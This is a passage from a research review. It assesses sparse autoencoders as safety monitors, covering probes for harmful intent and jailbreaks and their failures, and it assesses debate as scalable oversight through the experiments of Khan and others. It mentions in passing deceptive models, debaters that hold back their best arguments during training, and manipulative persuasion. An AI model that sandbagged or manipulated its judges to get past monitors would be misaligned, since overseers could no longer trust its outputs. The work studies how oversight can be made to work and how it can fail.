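One latent recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on the shifted data for this task, in which the texts were translated into French. The latent responded strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one, yet its automatically written description mentioned only living rooms and parlours, without specifying a language. A safety team that relied on such a description would think it was monitoring a concept rather than an English phrase.

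Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant latents caused the drop in AUC on shifted data. They had another language model rank eight latents by relevance, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. On two tasks this raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it, so the relevant latents themselves were failing to generalise.

### Better reconstruction, similar probes

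The Gemma Scope dictionaries gave the researchers a direct test of whether size helps. Averaged over all the tasks, the number of latents made almost no difference to the probes, and the slight trend favoured smaller dictionaries. The main experiments used dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. Over that range, OpenAI's law for 32 active latents predicts a fall of about 30% in reconstruction error, from 0.51 to 0.36. (That law describes a different model, so the figure is only a rough guide to what the extra latents should have bought.)

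SAEs that kept more latents active at once gave better probes, so in this one respect lower reconstruction error went with more useful probes. But keeping more latents active also makes an SAE harder to interpret, and it doesn't require a larger dictionary.

Newer designs also disappointed. Researchers had mostly justified them by their lower reconstruction error at a given number of active latents. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, each with 16,000 latents, on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Probes trained on the newer designs' latents did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the spread of the data.

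Anthropic had reported a more encouraging result in 2024, finding that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting text related to biological weapons. Its SAE probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they applied Anthropic's method to 60 randomly chosen tasks, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

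The baseline still used only the last token, though. Taking the highest value of each raw activation across a text, as Anthropic had done for its baseline, works poorly because a single dimension of the activations usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues instead used a baseline probe that learns how much weight to put on each token in the text. The SAE probes' share of wins then fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their apparent advantage had come from the weak baseline.

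Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that probing is itself a proxy. Even a dictionary that contained exactly the concepts a model uses might offer little advantage over a linear probe. They therefore did not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs, so it had more reason than most to hope they were useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported on recognising when a user is trying to get a model to do something harmful, a task that matters directly for safety. A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it, so a successful jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its rules) was still a positive example.

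The training data combined harmful requests from a public benchmark with ordinary instructions. The team attached four jailbreaks to harmful requests. It also turned some alarming text into harmless requests, such as by asking the model only to count the words. The out-of-distribution test, which checks whether a probe still works on unfamiliar kinds of data, used different datasets, two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks such as repeating a text in capitals. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test.

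A linear probe had a perfect AUC on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with around 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new in-distribution examples, but they were distinctly worse out of distribution. The team had predicted the opposite, expecting a probe with only a few meaningful inputs to be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

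The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations, which shows how much relevant information a reconstruction loses. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, the AUC fell by only 0.0018 on familiar data but by 0.048 out of distribution. If the probe on the original activations scores 0.999, the larger drop lowers the AUC to about 0.951, and the chance of ranking a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20.

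A loss like this can have little effect on reconstruction error, which weights each part of the activation by its squared size. Suppose the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts accounts for 0.1% of the variation in the activations. An SAE with an error of 0.300 could drop that direction completely and its error would rise to no more than 0.301, a change too small to see on a scaling curve.

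Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of reasons for the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. They may also have represented accidental patterns as well as the real signal, in which case a probe would not favor the signal. Better SAEs could fix some of these problems but not all. The test also left SAEs little room to outperform the linear probe, because no method could beat it by more than about 0.001, so their best possible result was effectively a tie.

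### Why Google DeepMind changed its priorities

After this work, the team deprioritized fundamental SAE research, at least temporarily. It reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, they should already enable something that simpler tools do not.

Smith and colleagues said their own result would not have been enough to change course, but other groups had found SAEs disappointing for probing, steering models and removing dangerous knowledge. The successes with clear baselines were mostly in niche settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (short codes for matching text). The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find cases where they outperform other methods, and speculated that interpretability researchers had over-invested in them.

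The team kept SAEs as one of its tools and said it might return to the research if somebody made progress on the main problems. It did not conclude that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them, and it said it could not easily tell which flaws were fundamental and which were fixable. In the meantime, it planned to study how training changes a model, models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason before answering.

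None of these reasons contradicts the scaling laws. Smith and colleagues accepted that researchers could keep improving reconstruction, but recommended that future SAE work focus much less on it. They even suggested looking for SAEs of acceptable quality that need less compute, although the curves are a reason to do the opposite. The team based its decision on the comparison with baselines, where a tool that needs almost no compute had done better on the task they cared about.

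### Steering

Smith and colleagues also cited evidence on steering, changing a model's output by altering its activations. Anthropic's most striking demonstrations had used steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of steering the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, at two layers each. It sampled 500 concepts for each test from the automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept should have had its own latent.

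The competing methods that needed training data received 144 examples per concept, which another language model generated. At less than $0.00006 each, they cost under a cent per concept. A language model then rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

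score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer rated zero on any question scores zero. This penalises a common fault of steering, where the model mentions the concept constantly and stops making sense.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detected concepts. In both tests, SAEs did worse than one of the simplest methods, which subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it.

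Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that this was unfair to SAEs because the descriptions were often at fault. If a latent labelled "baseball" really represents something else, strengthening it won't make a model talk about baseball. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and rarely on others. They kept the 50 best matches among latents that also strongly influenced the model's output, and tuned the steering strength separately for each.

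SAEs chosen in this way steered almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight and widely used form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. This suggests the latents were better than AxBench had made them look. But the results aren't directly comparable, because AxBench required a method to handle every concept it was given, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts with a well-matched latent. They also needed labelled data, which removes one of the main attractions of an SAE. If the best latents were already in the SAE but mislabelled, better labelling would help more than a larger dictionary.

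### How other measures changed with dictionary size

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested how dictionary size affects a wider set of measures. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, they compared dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

| Metric | Property measured | Change with a larger dictionary |
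| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when it uses the reconstruction | Generally better |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict a latent's activity from a description | Generally better |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent identifies a known concept | Little difference |
| Absorption | Whether latents for general concepts have unexpected gaps | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs |
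| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few latents removes a bias from a classifier | Worse for most designs, generally better for Matryoshka SAEs |

Absorption occurs because SAEs are trained to keep few latents active. A text about a pig should activate a latent for "pig" and another for "mammal". But the SAE can activate one fewer by folding the general concept into the "pig" latent, and the other latent then comes to represent "mammal, except pigs". Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words beginning with S that might work on 95% of them and inexplicably fail on the rest. A larger dictionary has room for more specific latents, so it can leave more of these gaps in the general ones. If this happened to a latent for deception, a monitor using it would miss any form of deception that had its own latent.

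Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, which helps preserve general concepts. At the usual levels of sparsity, they reconstruct activations slightly worse than the best rival designs, so someone choosing a design by its reconstruction error would reject them, even though they do better on most measures of how cleanly an SAE separates concepts.

The results show that reconstruction can improve while other properties of the same SAEs get worse, but they don't establish that larger dictionaries must have worse gaps. The largest dictionaries in this comparison were far smaller than OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE. All sizes were trained on the same amount of text, and the larger ones may have needed more.

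Even the improvement in interpretability is open to question. The score is an average over latents, and Smith and colleagues pointed out that it gives equal weight to latents that are rarely active and latents that are always active. They imagined a dictionary in which a few unreadable latents do all the reconstruction and a huge number of others each detect one pair of words. Its average score would be excellent, but on any given text a researcher would mostly see the unreadable latents. A larger dictionary could raise its score in a similar but milder way, by adding rare, simple latents.

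### An audit of the measures

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six of SAEBench's evaluations and found serious faults in two, one of which was spurious correlation removal. He tested them on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, so he could measure directly how well an SAE had recovered those features. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and added a perfect dictionary built from the true features.

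On spurious correlation removal, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The score's correlation with true quality was 0.65 when the test switched off 10 latents but −0.64 when it switched off 500, so better SAEs tended to score lower in the 500-latent version. On a real language model, the 500-latent score got worse as training went on. The lower scores Karvonen and colleagues found for larger dictionaries on this measure are therefore weak evidence that the latents got worse. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure, so the audit does not affect Karvonen and colleagues' absorption result.

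The most reliable evaluation used the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, but it has limits that affect their finding about newer designs. Chanin trained four similar variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, from different random starting points. With 16 latents per probe, the number used in the main comparison of the eight designs, a different variant scored best in each set of runs. The evaluation did separate designs that differed greatly, so it probably would not have missed a large improvement in the newer SAEs, but it could easily have missed a small one.

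Chanin's comparison of similar SAEs also helps explain why researchers kept optimising reconstruction. Only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish the variants with confidence, and 4 of those measured reconstruction. Squared error was the steadiest. A researcher who makes a small change to a design can see its effect clearly in the reconstruction error, but sees mostly noise in the other measures. This precision makes the error an attractive target, and a smooth scaling curve adds to its appeal without making it more relevant to practical tasks.

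### Random models and random dictionaries

A dictionary's score is hard to interpret without knowing how a meaningless dictionary would score. One control is to train an SAE on a language model with random parameters, which has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), and Kantamneni and colleagues cite their finding that the resulting latents were also interpretable, like those from trained models.

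A random model still processes real text, and its activations differ from word to word. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe, whether or not the model represents the word's meaning. An interpretable latent may therefore reflect a pattern in the text instead of something the model has learned.

Another control replaces the learned dictionary with random directions. According to Chanin, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and editing the model's behaviour. If that holds up, good scores on these tests are not evidence that training found the model's own concepts. It would also undermine the most encouraging trend in SAEBench outside reconstruction, which is that interpretability rises with dictionary size.

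Some evidence points the other way. In Chanin's artificial data, sparse probing tracked how well an SAE had recovered the true features, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on the relevant tasks. In SAEBench, SAE latents identified known concepts clearly better than the same number of raw activation dimensions. Smith and colleagues, despite their doubts, thought that SAEs find far more structure than chance would produce. The random controls don't show that SAEs learn nothing, but anyone who wants to use these scores to justify a larger dictionary should run the controls at each size and plot the difference.

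### Finding unknown concepts

The best defence of SAEs is that these tests use known concepts and so don't measure an SAE's main advantage. A linear probe needs someone to choose a concept and collect examples of it, and the tests supply both. An SAE needs neither, so it could reveal something that nobody had thought to look for.

While preparing data on harmful intent, the Google DeepMind team noticed that one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe trained on those data could have learned to treat a question mark as a sign that a prompt was harmless. The team corrected this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods, and said it might never have noticed the problem if it had used only linear probes. The linear probe was near-perfect and beat the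 SAE, but the SAE had helped clean the data used in the comparison.

Kantamneni and colleagues had similar experiences. In a dataset for telling human from chatbot writing, a latent with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The chatbot's texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent kept responding to sentences that were labelled "grammatical" but looked wrong, such as "He will can go". The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label in 25% of cases.

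They then tested the grammar latent against these new judgments. On the mislabelled sentences, it did considerably better than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. But its accuracy over all the sentences was about the same as the regression's, so it must have made more mistakes on the correctly labelled ones. The latent was still useful for locating errors in the data.

The researchers later found both problems without an SAE. They ran the logistic regression for chatbot writing on more than 2.5 million tokens of other text and saw that it, too, responded most to punctuation. Among sentences labelled grammatical, those that the grammar classifier most confidently called ungrammatical were also mostly mislabelled. This evidence suggests that SAEs are mainly more convenient, since public websites already offer SAE dictionaries with searchable descriptions. An SAE may also reveal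 several separate patterns that a linear probe blends into one direction.

These discoveries were about datasets, and they give little support to training larger SAEs on the most advanced models. Smith and colleagues noted that researchers can use an SAE from a small model to inspect data, even data meant for training a larger one. Finding an unknown problem in the model itself would be more valuable for safety. Smith and colleagues were most hopeful about using SAEs to investigate mysterious failures, and saw some promise in using them to audit models. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 project that used SAEs to identify misaligned features in a preference model, a kind of model developers use to train assistants. But they describe the few positive results of this sort as detailed studies of single examples, with baselines of varying rigour.

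Dictionary size plausibly matters more for discovery than for probing. Under the frequency rule Templeton and colleagues found, a larger dictionary should have latents for rarer concepts. The grammar latent did come from a dictionary of 1 million latents, the largest that Kantamneni and colleagues used in their main experiments. But this is a single case, and logistic regression found the same kind of error without a dictionary. Larger dictionaries also split concepts into more pieces and may leave more gaps in the general ones, which gives a person more to read and more ways to be misled.

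Chance also strongly affects which latents an SAE learns. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two training runs of the same SAE from different random starting points produce dictionaries that share only about 30% of their latents. A team that searches one dictionary and finds no latent for, say, sabotage cannot conclude that the model lacks the concept, because another run might have produced that latent.

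## Debate: judge accuracy and debater strength

In debate, a second model of equal ability looks for flaws in the first model's answer, because it wins if it can show them to a weaker judge. By contrast, a researcher who searches a model's activations for signs of sabotage has to find them without the model's help. Debate also started from a theory that suggests which way its scaling curve should go.

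### Why stronger debaters should help the judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for training AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but each debater has a reason to mention what the other left out.

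The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This can be proved for some problems. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below one million, and the judge can't count them. She has to split her total into a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check for primality. Alice always loses if her total is false, as long as Bob can tell at each step which count is wrong.

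Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. Without an opposing debater, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check.

The outcome is much less clear when people judge arguments in ordinary language. As both debaters get stronger, the honest one gets better at exposing flaws and the dishonest one gets better at hiding them, so whether judge accuracy rises or falls depends on which debater improves more. The theorem concerns perfect play, so it doesn't settle what happens when debaters play less than perfectly, and Irving and colleagues said that whether lying is harder in any particular setting is an empirical question. A curve of judge accuracy against debater strength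 therefore tests the theory as well as the technique. The theory predicts a rise only if the two debaters are about equally strong and the judge is good enough to follow their arguments.

In the researchers' own experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing six pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with pixels the debaters chose. The researchers did not vary the debaters' strength, so the experiment couldn't show how judge accuracy changes with it.

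### Debates about stories that the judge cannot read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, plotted judge accuracy against debater strength for language models. Earlier experiments had given little reason to expect that debate would help. Judges did not become significantly more accurate when they read one or two turns of human-written argument about the same kind of question. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate helped when skilled humans argued in longer exchanges, but not when language models argued.

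Each debate ran as follows.

1. The researchers took a difficult reading-comprehension question about a science-fiction story of roughly 7,000 tokens, with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.
2. They assigned one answer to each debater. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge could not.
3. The debaters argued for three rounds, writing at the same time within each round, with at most 150 words per argument.
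4. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified only if the words matched.
5. The judge read the whole debate and chose an answer.

The researchers made 20 debaters of different strengths from four models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. They strengthened the models in two ways. The more effective was best-of-N sampling, in which the debater wrote N versions of an argument (up to 32) and GPT-4-Turbo, without seeing the story, picked the one it rated most convincing. The other was critique and refinement, in which a model that had read the story wrote up to 16 critiques of an argument, GPT-4-Turbo chose the most helpful, and the debater used it to revise the argument.

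The researchers compared debate with consultancy, which "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" introduced. In consultancy, a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge asks it questions. A consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge read about the same amount in both procedures.

### How Elo became the horizontal axis

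To plot accuracy against debater strength, Khan and colleagues needed one number for strength. They used the Elo rating, which comes from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected share of questions on which the judge sides with the first is

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

With a 200-point lead, the exponent is −0.5, and the win rate is 1 / (1 + 0.316), or about 76%. Only differences in rating affect the win rate, so the researchers set plain Claude 2.1's rating to zero.

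The 20 debaters played 40 matches on 291 questions, mostly against opponents with similar records. In each match, the two debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers in between, so neither benefited from having the easier side. Khan and colleagues then found the ratings that best fitted the results. They called a debater's rating, averaged over arguing for right and wrong answers, its aggregate Elo. Unlike PGR, aggregate Elo requires only the judge's verdicts and not the correct answers, so a developer could measure debater strength even on questions that nobody can answer.

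The researchers also calculated two separate ratings for each debater, one for arguing the correct answer and one for arguing the wrong answer. When a debater faces its own copy, the expected accuracy of the judge depends only on the difference between these ratings:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(correct rating − incorrect rating)/400))

If the difference is zero, the judge does no better than guessing. A difference of 100 points gives an accuracy of 64%, and 200 points gives 76%. If extra strength helped both sides equally, the difference would stay the same and the curve would be flat. Judge accuracy can rise only if extra strength helps debaters more when they argue for the truth than when they argue against it.

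### The two curves

Khan and colleagues found that debaters earned higher ratings when defending the correct answer, and that this advantage grew with aggregate Elo. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and found that aggregate Elo correlated strongly with judge accuracy.

Consultants showed the opposite trend. As best-of-N sampling made them more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because the sampling helped consultants more when they were wrong.

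Khan and colleagues repeated the judging with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three judges at every level of debater strength, but accuracy rose with debater Elo for all of them. The results for the other two judges are useful because GPT-4-Turbo had also selected the arguments, and they show that the rise was not limited to the model whose preferences the debaters had exploited.

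With the strong best-of-16 version of GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant, the accuracies were as follows.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | Probably at least 89% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The accuracy estimate for people who had read the story comes from earlier work on the same dataset. Khan and colleagues also used the performance gap recovered (PGR) formula, replacing the weak supervisor with an unaided judge and the strong ceiling with a judge who had read the story. Debate recovered about 60% of the gap for model judges.

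In the main test with people, 21 paid judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. Judges were better at knowing when they might be wrong in debates. When the researchers kept only the verdicts that judges gave with at least 75% confidence in non-interactive debates, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

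### Why the consultancy curve matters

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The consultants came from the same models, read the same stories and used the same quotation checker, but argued without an opponent, so persuasive skill alone was not enough to help the judge. The contrast suggests that the judge benefits from hearing a case against each answer. Results from debates alone could have had other explanations, because stronger models write more clearly and quote more accurately, and developers have trained them to be helpful and honest. Any of these might improve a judge's accuracy even without an opponent.

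The fall in the consultancy curve is less surprising because the procedure partly guarantees it. Suppose a judge agrees with a correct consultant 90% of the time and with a wrong one 60% of the time. The judge's accuracy is the average of 90% and 40%, or 65%. If more persuasive consultants raise those rates to 95% and 80%, accuracy drops to 57.5%. If consultants always persuaded the judge, accuracy would be 50%. Khan and colleagues built this endpoint into their fitted line by adding an artificial point at 50% accuracy. In debate, every win for one side is a loss for the other, so the procedure doesn't itself push accuracy up or down as debaters become more persuasive. The rising debate curve is therefore more informative than the falling consultancy curve.

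In consultancy, however, the judge hears only one side, and nobody rebuts it. Comparing consultancy with debate can't show which of these two differences matters, although Irving's theory is mainly about rebuttal. Two of Khan and colleagues' other results suggest that rebuttal contributed little. Model judges did best after only one or two rounds, and debaters can't answer each other until the second. Judges were also considerably more accurate when they saw quotations without arguments than with them, because free-form argument helped the debater with the wrong answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael later had judges read a case for each answer without rebuttals, which closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024).

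A simpler explanation of the rising curve is that the story contains better evidence for the true answer, and stronger debaters are better at finding it. The strengthened debaters did use more verified quotations than the plain versions of the same models. The debater arguing for the true answer would still have an advantage, but it would depend on a text that both sides can quote and a program that can check the quotations.

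### What the curve leaves open

Khan and colleagues called the curve "weak evidence that under optimal play debate produces truthful information", but their debaters were far from optimal. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the debater with the correct answer had used its evidence badly in 67% of cases, often by missing a quotation that would have settled the question. Better debaters could fix this, which is a reason to expect the curve to keep rising for a while. But it also means the experiment hardly tested the most important situation, in which both sides play so well that the honest debater's only advantage is that lying is harder.

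The debaters also varied little in strength. Averaged over the three model judges, best-of-16 GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and best-of-16 GPT-3.5-Turbo had a rating of −60. By the Elo formula, the weaker debater would still win on about a quarter of questions. Going from best-of-16 to best-of-32 did not clearly strengthen GPT-4-Turbo, though the researchers suspected this was because they had changed how they sampled the arguments.

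A debater's Elo rating also depends on the judge. In one match between a Claude 2.1 debater and plain GPT-3.5-Turbo, the Claude debater won 86.5% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 79% with Claude 2.1 and 70.5% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges saw identical debates, yet these win rates convert to Elo leads of about 320, 230 and 150 points. A developer could compare debaters from two studies by their ratings only if the judges were the same.

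The problem is more serious for human judges, whom debate is meant to help. Khan and colleagues tested people with two weaker debaters, which model judges had rated at 79 and −60. Human judges were less accurate with both than with the strongest debater, as the curve predicts. But their accuracy was very similar with the two weaker debaters, whose ratings were 139 points apart, more than twice the gap between the better of them and the strongest debater. The researchers concluded that people and language models find different things persuasive. The tests also used different questions, so the human results support the direction of the trend but are weak evidence of its shape.

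#### Selection instead of training

Irving and colleagues wanted to train models to win debates, whereas Khan and colleagues chose the best of the arguments that existing models produced. Choosing the best of 16 arguments can make any given argument at most 16 times as likely to appear. If a model would use some manipulative trick once in a million arguments, selection would raise that to at most about once in 62,500, which the experiment would almost certainly miss. Training could make the model use the trick routinely. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training a superhuman system to be as convincing as possible "sounds dangerous".

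The models had also been through training that encourages honesty. When assigned the wrong answer, they sometimes conceded, which made it easy for the judge to pick the right one. To reduce this, the researchers adjusted the debaters' instructions and chose among them by Elo instead of accuracy, since a debater that concedes loses points. But some reluctance to lie may remain, and Khan and colleagues noted that debate might not work with deceptive models. Arnesen and colleagues later trained debaters directly and found a smaller rise in judge accuracy.

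#### A judge who knows less but reasons as well

In the main experiment, the judge was as capable as the best debater and lacked only the story. Irving and colleagues had recommended using a debater that "knows more" than the judge as a substitute for one that "thinks better", because no superhuman systems were available for experiments. This is a reasonable first test, but a future judge may also be unable to follow the argument, and hiding the story does not make the reasoning any harder to follow.

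Before settling on the stories, Khan and colleagues tried debates without hidden information. On nine of ten public benchmarks, debate with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge did worse than the best simple way of asking GPT-4 directly. When GPT-4 debated and the less capable Claude 2 judged, debate did not improve on Claude 2's unaided answers. They attributed the second result to the judge's limited reasoning and thought better models might change it. So the researchers already had evidence in 2024 that their curve depended on the hidden text.

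#### Two answers and a checkable text

Every question had exactly two candidate answers, one of them correct. In practice, both debaters may be wrong, or the best answer may be that nobody knows. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own answers and to get credit for admitting ignorance when they could justify doing so. Assigning one side to lie, which they recommended for experiments, is still a fair test of whether honesty wins, but it can't show whether debaters who choose their own answers will choose truthful ones.

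The quotations made lying harder. Khan and colleagues pointed out that without them, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was right, and judges did worse when the researchers removed quotations. Mathematicians and experimental scientists have their own ways of checking claims, but a dispute over whether a research plan is sound may not depend on anything a program can look up.

### Who used the result

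Khan and colleagues used the trend to argue for more work on their technique. They wrote that the trend suggested even stronger debaters would make judges more accurate, and that it opened the way to training models through debate. Their paper won a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* covers it in a review of the evidence for debate.

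Arnesen and colleagues stated the extrapolation most plainly. They plotted judge accuracy against debater skill because they consider a positive trend evidence that an oversight method will keep working with more advanced AI systems. This is the second premise of the argument for investment, and a trend among models of similar generations is not enough to establish it. Later experiments in other settings also found a positive trend, but *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that the effect was relatively small.

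The UK AI Security Institute made the clearest commitment of resources. *UK AISI Alignment Team* (Hilton, 2025) described scalable oversight as the initial focus of the institute's new team. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) set out what a developer would have to prove to claim that debate training had made a system safe. In a forum post with the same title, the team, which included Irving, said it aimed to "dramatically scale up" research on debate for superhuman systems.

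But the curve played only a small part in that decision. Buhl and colleagues cited Khan and colleagues among the evidence that debate helps when debaters have more information than the judge, but added that the benefit had not so far extended to cases where they have little or no more. Their case for funding rests mainly on theory and on a list of unsolved problems. One is how to show that a model is not deliberately avoiding its best arguments during training. Another is how to stop a debater from winning with an argument so complicated that neither side can find the flaw.

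As with sparse autoencoders, researchers chose debate before they had the curve, which then gave them a reason to continue. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a set of slides about work in progress at Anthropic, had already named debate between AI systems as the primary agenda for scalable oversight. Bowman later helped write the paper with Khan.

Safety funding may also do little to increase debaters' persuasiveness, which is the curve's horizontal axis. Khan and colleagues found that the choice of base model predicted persuasiveness better than best-of-N or critiques did, and developers are already paying for better base models. A funder could instead pay to train debaters, improve judges and test debate on tasks without a hidden text, none of which appears on the horizontal axis.

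## Debate on other tasks, with other judges and in training

Khan and colleagues' curve rose on one kind of question, about stories that the judge could not read. Researchers have since changed the tasks, the judges and the procedures they compare debate with, and have trained models on the outcomes of debates. Debate still helped some judges, but the curve usually rose less with debater strength, or did not rise at all.

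### Nine tasks instead of one

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a Google DeepMind team repeated the experiment on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In the three extractive tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the five closed tasks, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge and debaters had the same information. The last task used questions with images that everyone could see.

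The debaters were instances of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. But consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a better baseline is the same judge answering alone.

| Judge | Debate against answering alone, extractive tasks | Debate against answering alone, closed tasks |
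| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as debaters) | Better | Worse |

In the closed tasks, the judge lacks skill instead of information, a case the story questions didn't cover. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges for this case because they were weaker than the debaters but probably able to follow them. One gained a little from debate, and the other gained nothing measurable. On the extractive tasks, all four judges did best when they could read the article.

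The team also rated five debaters of different strengths. On the extractive tasks, debaters with higher Elo ratings made the judge more accurate, though by less than Khan and colleagues had found. On the closed tasks, the debaters differed little in rating or judge accuracy. All five were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with their rating. The earlier curve had risen because the advantage did grow with rating.

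Best-of-N sampling, in which a debater picked the best of four arguments, also gave a discouraging result. It seemed to raise the debater's rating but did not significantly improve judge accuracy, although Khan and colleagues had relied on the same technique to produce stronger debaters. The two teams chose the best argument differently, which may partly explain the result. The debaters in the rating experiment also made only opening arguments, so the stronger ones had no chance to expose the weaker ones' mistakes.

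### What happens as the gap widens

Khan and colleagues measured debaters by their persuasiveness. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured general ability instead, and varied the judges as well as the debaters. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. By the Elo formula, people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 91% of the time if the gap were 400 points.

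They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. Every model plays both roles and gets a separate Elo rating for each. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents. The researchers assume that a model's rating in the game depends on its general rating g as follows:

- If g is below a threshold g₁, the game rating is E₁, because the model is too weak to play properly.
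- Between g₁ and a second threshold g₂, the game rating is E₁ + α·(g − g₁), so it rises in a straight line with slope α.
- Above g₂, the game rating stays at its maximum, because the model has nothing left to learn about the game.

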